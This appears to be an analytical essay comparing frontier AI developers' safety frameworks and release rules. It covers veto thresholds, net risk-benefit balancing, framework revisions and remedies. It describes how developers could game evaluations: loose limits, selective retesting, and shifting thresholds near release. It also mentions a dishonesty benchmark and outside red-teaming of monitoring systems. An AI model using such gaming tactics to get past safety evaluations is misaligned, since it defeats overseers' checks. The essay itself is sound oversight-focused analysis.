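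Google DeepMind gives benefits a limited role. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the remaining risk must be acceptable and the weights must have enough protection against theft. Google DeepMind can drop the second requirement if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Without this exception, it could never publish such a model's weights, because published weights can't be protected from theft. The first requirement still applies, so the company would have to find the risk acceptable after users had removed the safeguards. But it doesn't define "acceptable", and it describes its judgment as "balancing safety with innovation", so benefits could influence that requirement too.

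Microsoft's "holistic risk assessment" concerns only how dangerous an ability is, so it is not net balancing. Microsoft considers society's defences and how much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and both can lower the model's rating. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The earlier version that METR quotes was a hybrid rule, because staff who recommended a release also had to argue that "the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any residual risk".

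Under Amazon's plainer rule, the company will not deploy a model above a threshold until the model has adequate safeguards. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) reports that Amazon tested Nova Premier and found it safe for public release under this framework. Amazon both set the thresholds and judged the result.

xAI has changed its rule the most. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, made release conditional on two test results. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI also allowed for expected benefits to outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December,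 kept both numbers and the clause about benefits. In June 2026 xAI removed all three. It now relies on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which gives outsiders no figure to hold it to.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts include promises of very different strength. The nine include Amazon's clear commitment not to deploy, and the eight include Nvidia's statement that it has mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". METR made the comparison before Anthropic and Meta revised their frameworks in 2026, so fewer companies probably make a firm promise now.

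### How a developer can get past a veto

Near a veto limit, a small change in a measurement can decide whether a company has a product to sell. In the invented example, a model with an uplift of 1.09 passes and one with 1.11 fails. If the second model would bring in £500 million a year, all of that revenue depends on a difference of 0.02. The developer could get the result it wants by choosing a loose limit, leaving some dangers out, testing weakly, or changing the limit as a model approaches it.

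xAI and Meta have both set limits that look loose. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases on MASK would have met xAI's, and Muse Spark came in just under Meta's example limit of 50% for harmful actions. Neither company explains why it chose one half, so there is no way to tell whether it picked the number to let its models pass. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects to the test itself, arguing that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If that is right, even a strict limit on MASK would have given little protection.

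xAI's limit on restricted questions was stricter, but it might not have stopped a persistent user. If someone asked 20 questions and each had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, they would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. xAI also used an internal set of questions, so outsiders could not have repeated the test.

A developer can also define the rules so that they don't cover a model or a danger. Meta's framework did not apply to Muse Glimmer because Meta had limited it to more capable models. Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy two months before it withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

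Laws seem to have pushed companies to cover a wider range of risks. Microsoft's earlier framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, according to METR. The February 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it includes all four risks the EU Code requires companies to consider. xAI lists the same four and cites the Code. In August 2025, xAI focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By December it had adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

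Weak testing is harder to detect because the developer usually designs the tests and decides when they are finished. In February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. According to the model's system card, the company asked 16 of its technical staff whether further work could make this possible within three months. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could reach the intended threshold.

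Anthropic had a reason to ask again, since several of the five had given answers that seemed to contradict each other. But it does not report asking the other eleven whether they had misunderstood. Checking only unwelcome results creates a bias even if each check is honest. If a model has a 50% chance of failing a noisy test, and the developer repeats the test after each failure, up to three tests in all, the model has an 87.5% chance of passing.

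A veto can also give a developer reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters, and Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards when Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold. If the veto is conditional, a developer can make a hosted model that reaches the limit safe enough to release, which may be easier than defending a doubtful test. A developer of open weights rarely has this option, so it has more to gain from a favourable measurement, and outsiders have more reason to check its tests.

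A written limit also makes it easier to see when a company has broken or changed its promise. People noticed that Meta no longer promised to "stop development" because the earlier framework had used those words. If Meta had promised only to weigh risks and benefits, it could have become more lenient without changing the text. A vague limit offers little of this advantage, because outsiders can't check whether a risk was "acceptable" unless the company explains what it means by that. They can check whether a model answered 1 in 20 questions if they have the questions.

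### Whether revisions reflect learning

Companies can reply that they change their limits because they learn more about the risks. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict controls. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, the company published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Tests and models changed a great deal in that time, so a company that never revised its limits would have kept some bad ones.

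The latest of these revisions supports the reply because it made the framework stricter. The summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for misuse. Google DeepMind also tightened its release rule. In the version METR quotes, the company would consider a risk acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions were met. The new version omits "for example", so the company can no longer treat the conditions as just examples.

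Some other revisions came at convenient times for the developers. Anthropic twice changed a threshold within about two weeks of judging a model against it, and Meta clarified that it could release high-risk models with safeguards in the month it reported on Muse Spark.

The timing alone does not show that the companies changed their limits to get their models released. A company learns most about a limit when a model approaches it, because staff then have to apply the definition to real results. It could change the limit at that point because of what it learned or because it wanted a looser one.

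The direction of the change and the reason for it are more informative. Google DeepMind made its rules stricter after Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold. New laws might explain that, but a wish to release models easily would not. A company would be justified in loosening a limit if it found that an ability was less dangerous than it had thought. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, but its main reasons for dropping the pause rule were that rivals might continue and that it might be unable to build the required safeguards. These are reasons to think the rule would be burdensome to keep, not that the models were safer.

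Outside ratings do not show a clear penalty for these changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade five months after Anthropic dropped the pause rule. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. But the index covers six areas, and Anthropic earned its grade partly through transparency and technical research, so a company could weaken its release rule and still rise in the ranking.

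*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines the written rules more closely, assessing each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This is a better way to compare promises, but it can't show whether companies keep them. For example, Anthropic would have scored the same for its safeguards whether or not its weapons filters had covered contractors' conversations.

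### How a developer can tilt a balance

Under net balancing, the developer has to estimate more numbers, and it can shade each of them a little. Take the invented open-weight model in the case where an attack would kill 100 million people. The honest balance is −3,300 lives a year. Suppose the developer raises its estimate of the lives saved by medical research from 1,000 to 1,500. It also halves its estimates of how likely an attack is without the model and how many people the attack would kill. The model then adds 2 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 million people, which comes to 1,000 expected deaths. The balance becomes

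$$1{,}500 - 300 - 1{,}000 = +200,$$

so the developer releases the model. None of the three estimates has changed by more than a factor of two, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

The veto in the example is no harder to defeat. If the developer halves its estimate of the chance of an attack without the model and lowers its estimate of the uplift from 1.4 to 1.2, the estimated added risk falls from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the limit. But a veto does leave outsiders fewer numbers to check. They could dispute the uplift by running another laboratory trial, though it would have to be large. They have no comparable way to test the death toll of an attack that has never happened. A capability threshold is easier to check than either rule, because outsiders can test the model directly.

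The closest example of how a developer could inflate benefits is an Anthropic Risk Report that counts the company's own influence on the industry as a benefit. It shows how much discretion the method gives developers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has exaggerated. None of the developers in the table has published a numerical balance of risks and benefits, so there is little evidence about how often developers would inflate benefits or leave out uncertain harms.

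Net balancing also helps a developer that is trying to decide well. Such a developer would not withhold the model with an uplift of 1.11 over such a small breach, and it may find bad news easier to admit. When Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in August 2026, it could still release its next model. If the higher rating had automatically blocked the release, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep the lower one. Anthropic also published its reasoning, which allowed METR to question its methods. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company may report a risk more openly when the report has milder consequences for the company.

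### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to decide on the limit and the test before anyone knows the result. METR quotes a rule from Magic, a company that develops AI for programming. If one of Magic's models exceeded a set score on a programming test before the company had adequate tests for dangerous abilities, Magic would halt development until those tests were ready, so a company with this rule can't gain by delaying its safety tests.

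Google DeepMind leaves itself more freedom. After a model has reached an alert threshold, the company may change the threshold if it considers the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. It may also wait until a model reaches a critical level to choose the safeguards for that level. This lets the company respond to current threats, but the people setting the requirements may already know what the model can do and want to release it.

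A permanent limit would prevent a company from correcting mistakes. As a compromise, companies could tighten a limit immediately but apply a looser one only to models they had not yet started testing. Under that rule, Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons, adopted two weeks before its finding on Mythos 5, probably would not have applied to that model. Anthropic might have reached the same finding, but the timing would have raised fewer doubts.

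Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because the company works with a variety of outside testers.

Evaluators often depend on the company they are checking. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download the weights. Open weights make independent testing easier, but usually only after the release that the tests should have informed. For a closed model, the company can decide who gets access, how long they have and what they may publish, so an evaluator that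 wants access again has a reason to be lenient.

Companies can reduce this problem by letting someone other than the model's developers choose the evaluators. At Microsoft, staff who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside experts. A regulator could go further and assign the evaluators itself, so a company couldn't look for the most lenient one.

Under net balancing, the developer could publish its estimates of both benefits and risks. Stating the point at which the decision would change would help most. In the invented example, the developer could explain that publishing the weights does more good than harm only if an attack would kill fewer than 17.5 million people. Readers could then judge the decision without accepting the developer's guess about the death toll.

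Published estimates would also let people judge developers by their record. If a company claimed a model would save 1,000 lives a year and researchers later found it saved 100, people could be more skeptical of the company's next claim. This check would not work for a rare catastrophe. Even with the invented model on the open internet, more than 99.9% of years would pass without an attack, so a developer that had underestimated the risk would probably look right for a long time.

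The last remedy is to separate the people who assess a model from those who build and sell it. The frameworks that METR compares differ widely on this. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gives its Chief Scientist final authority over whether a product is safe. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee decides. Meta's arrangement is closer to Cohere's, because the executive who approves Muse models also leads their development. A board is less involved in development, but its members still have a duty to a company that needs products to sell.

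An outside body could be more independent, but it might refuse too many models, especially if it had to decide how much benefit was worth a given risk. People would blame it if someone used a model it had approved in an attack, but few would notice if patients died because it had refused a useful one. Checking whether a model meets a published limit leaves less room for this bias, so an outside body is better suited to enforcing a veto than to weighing benefits against risks.
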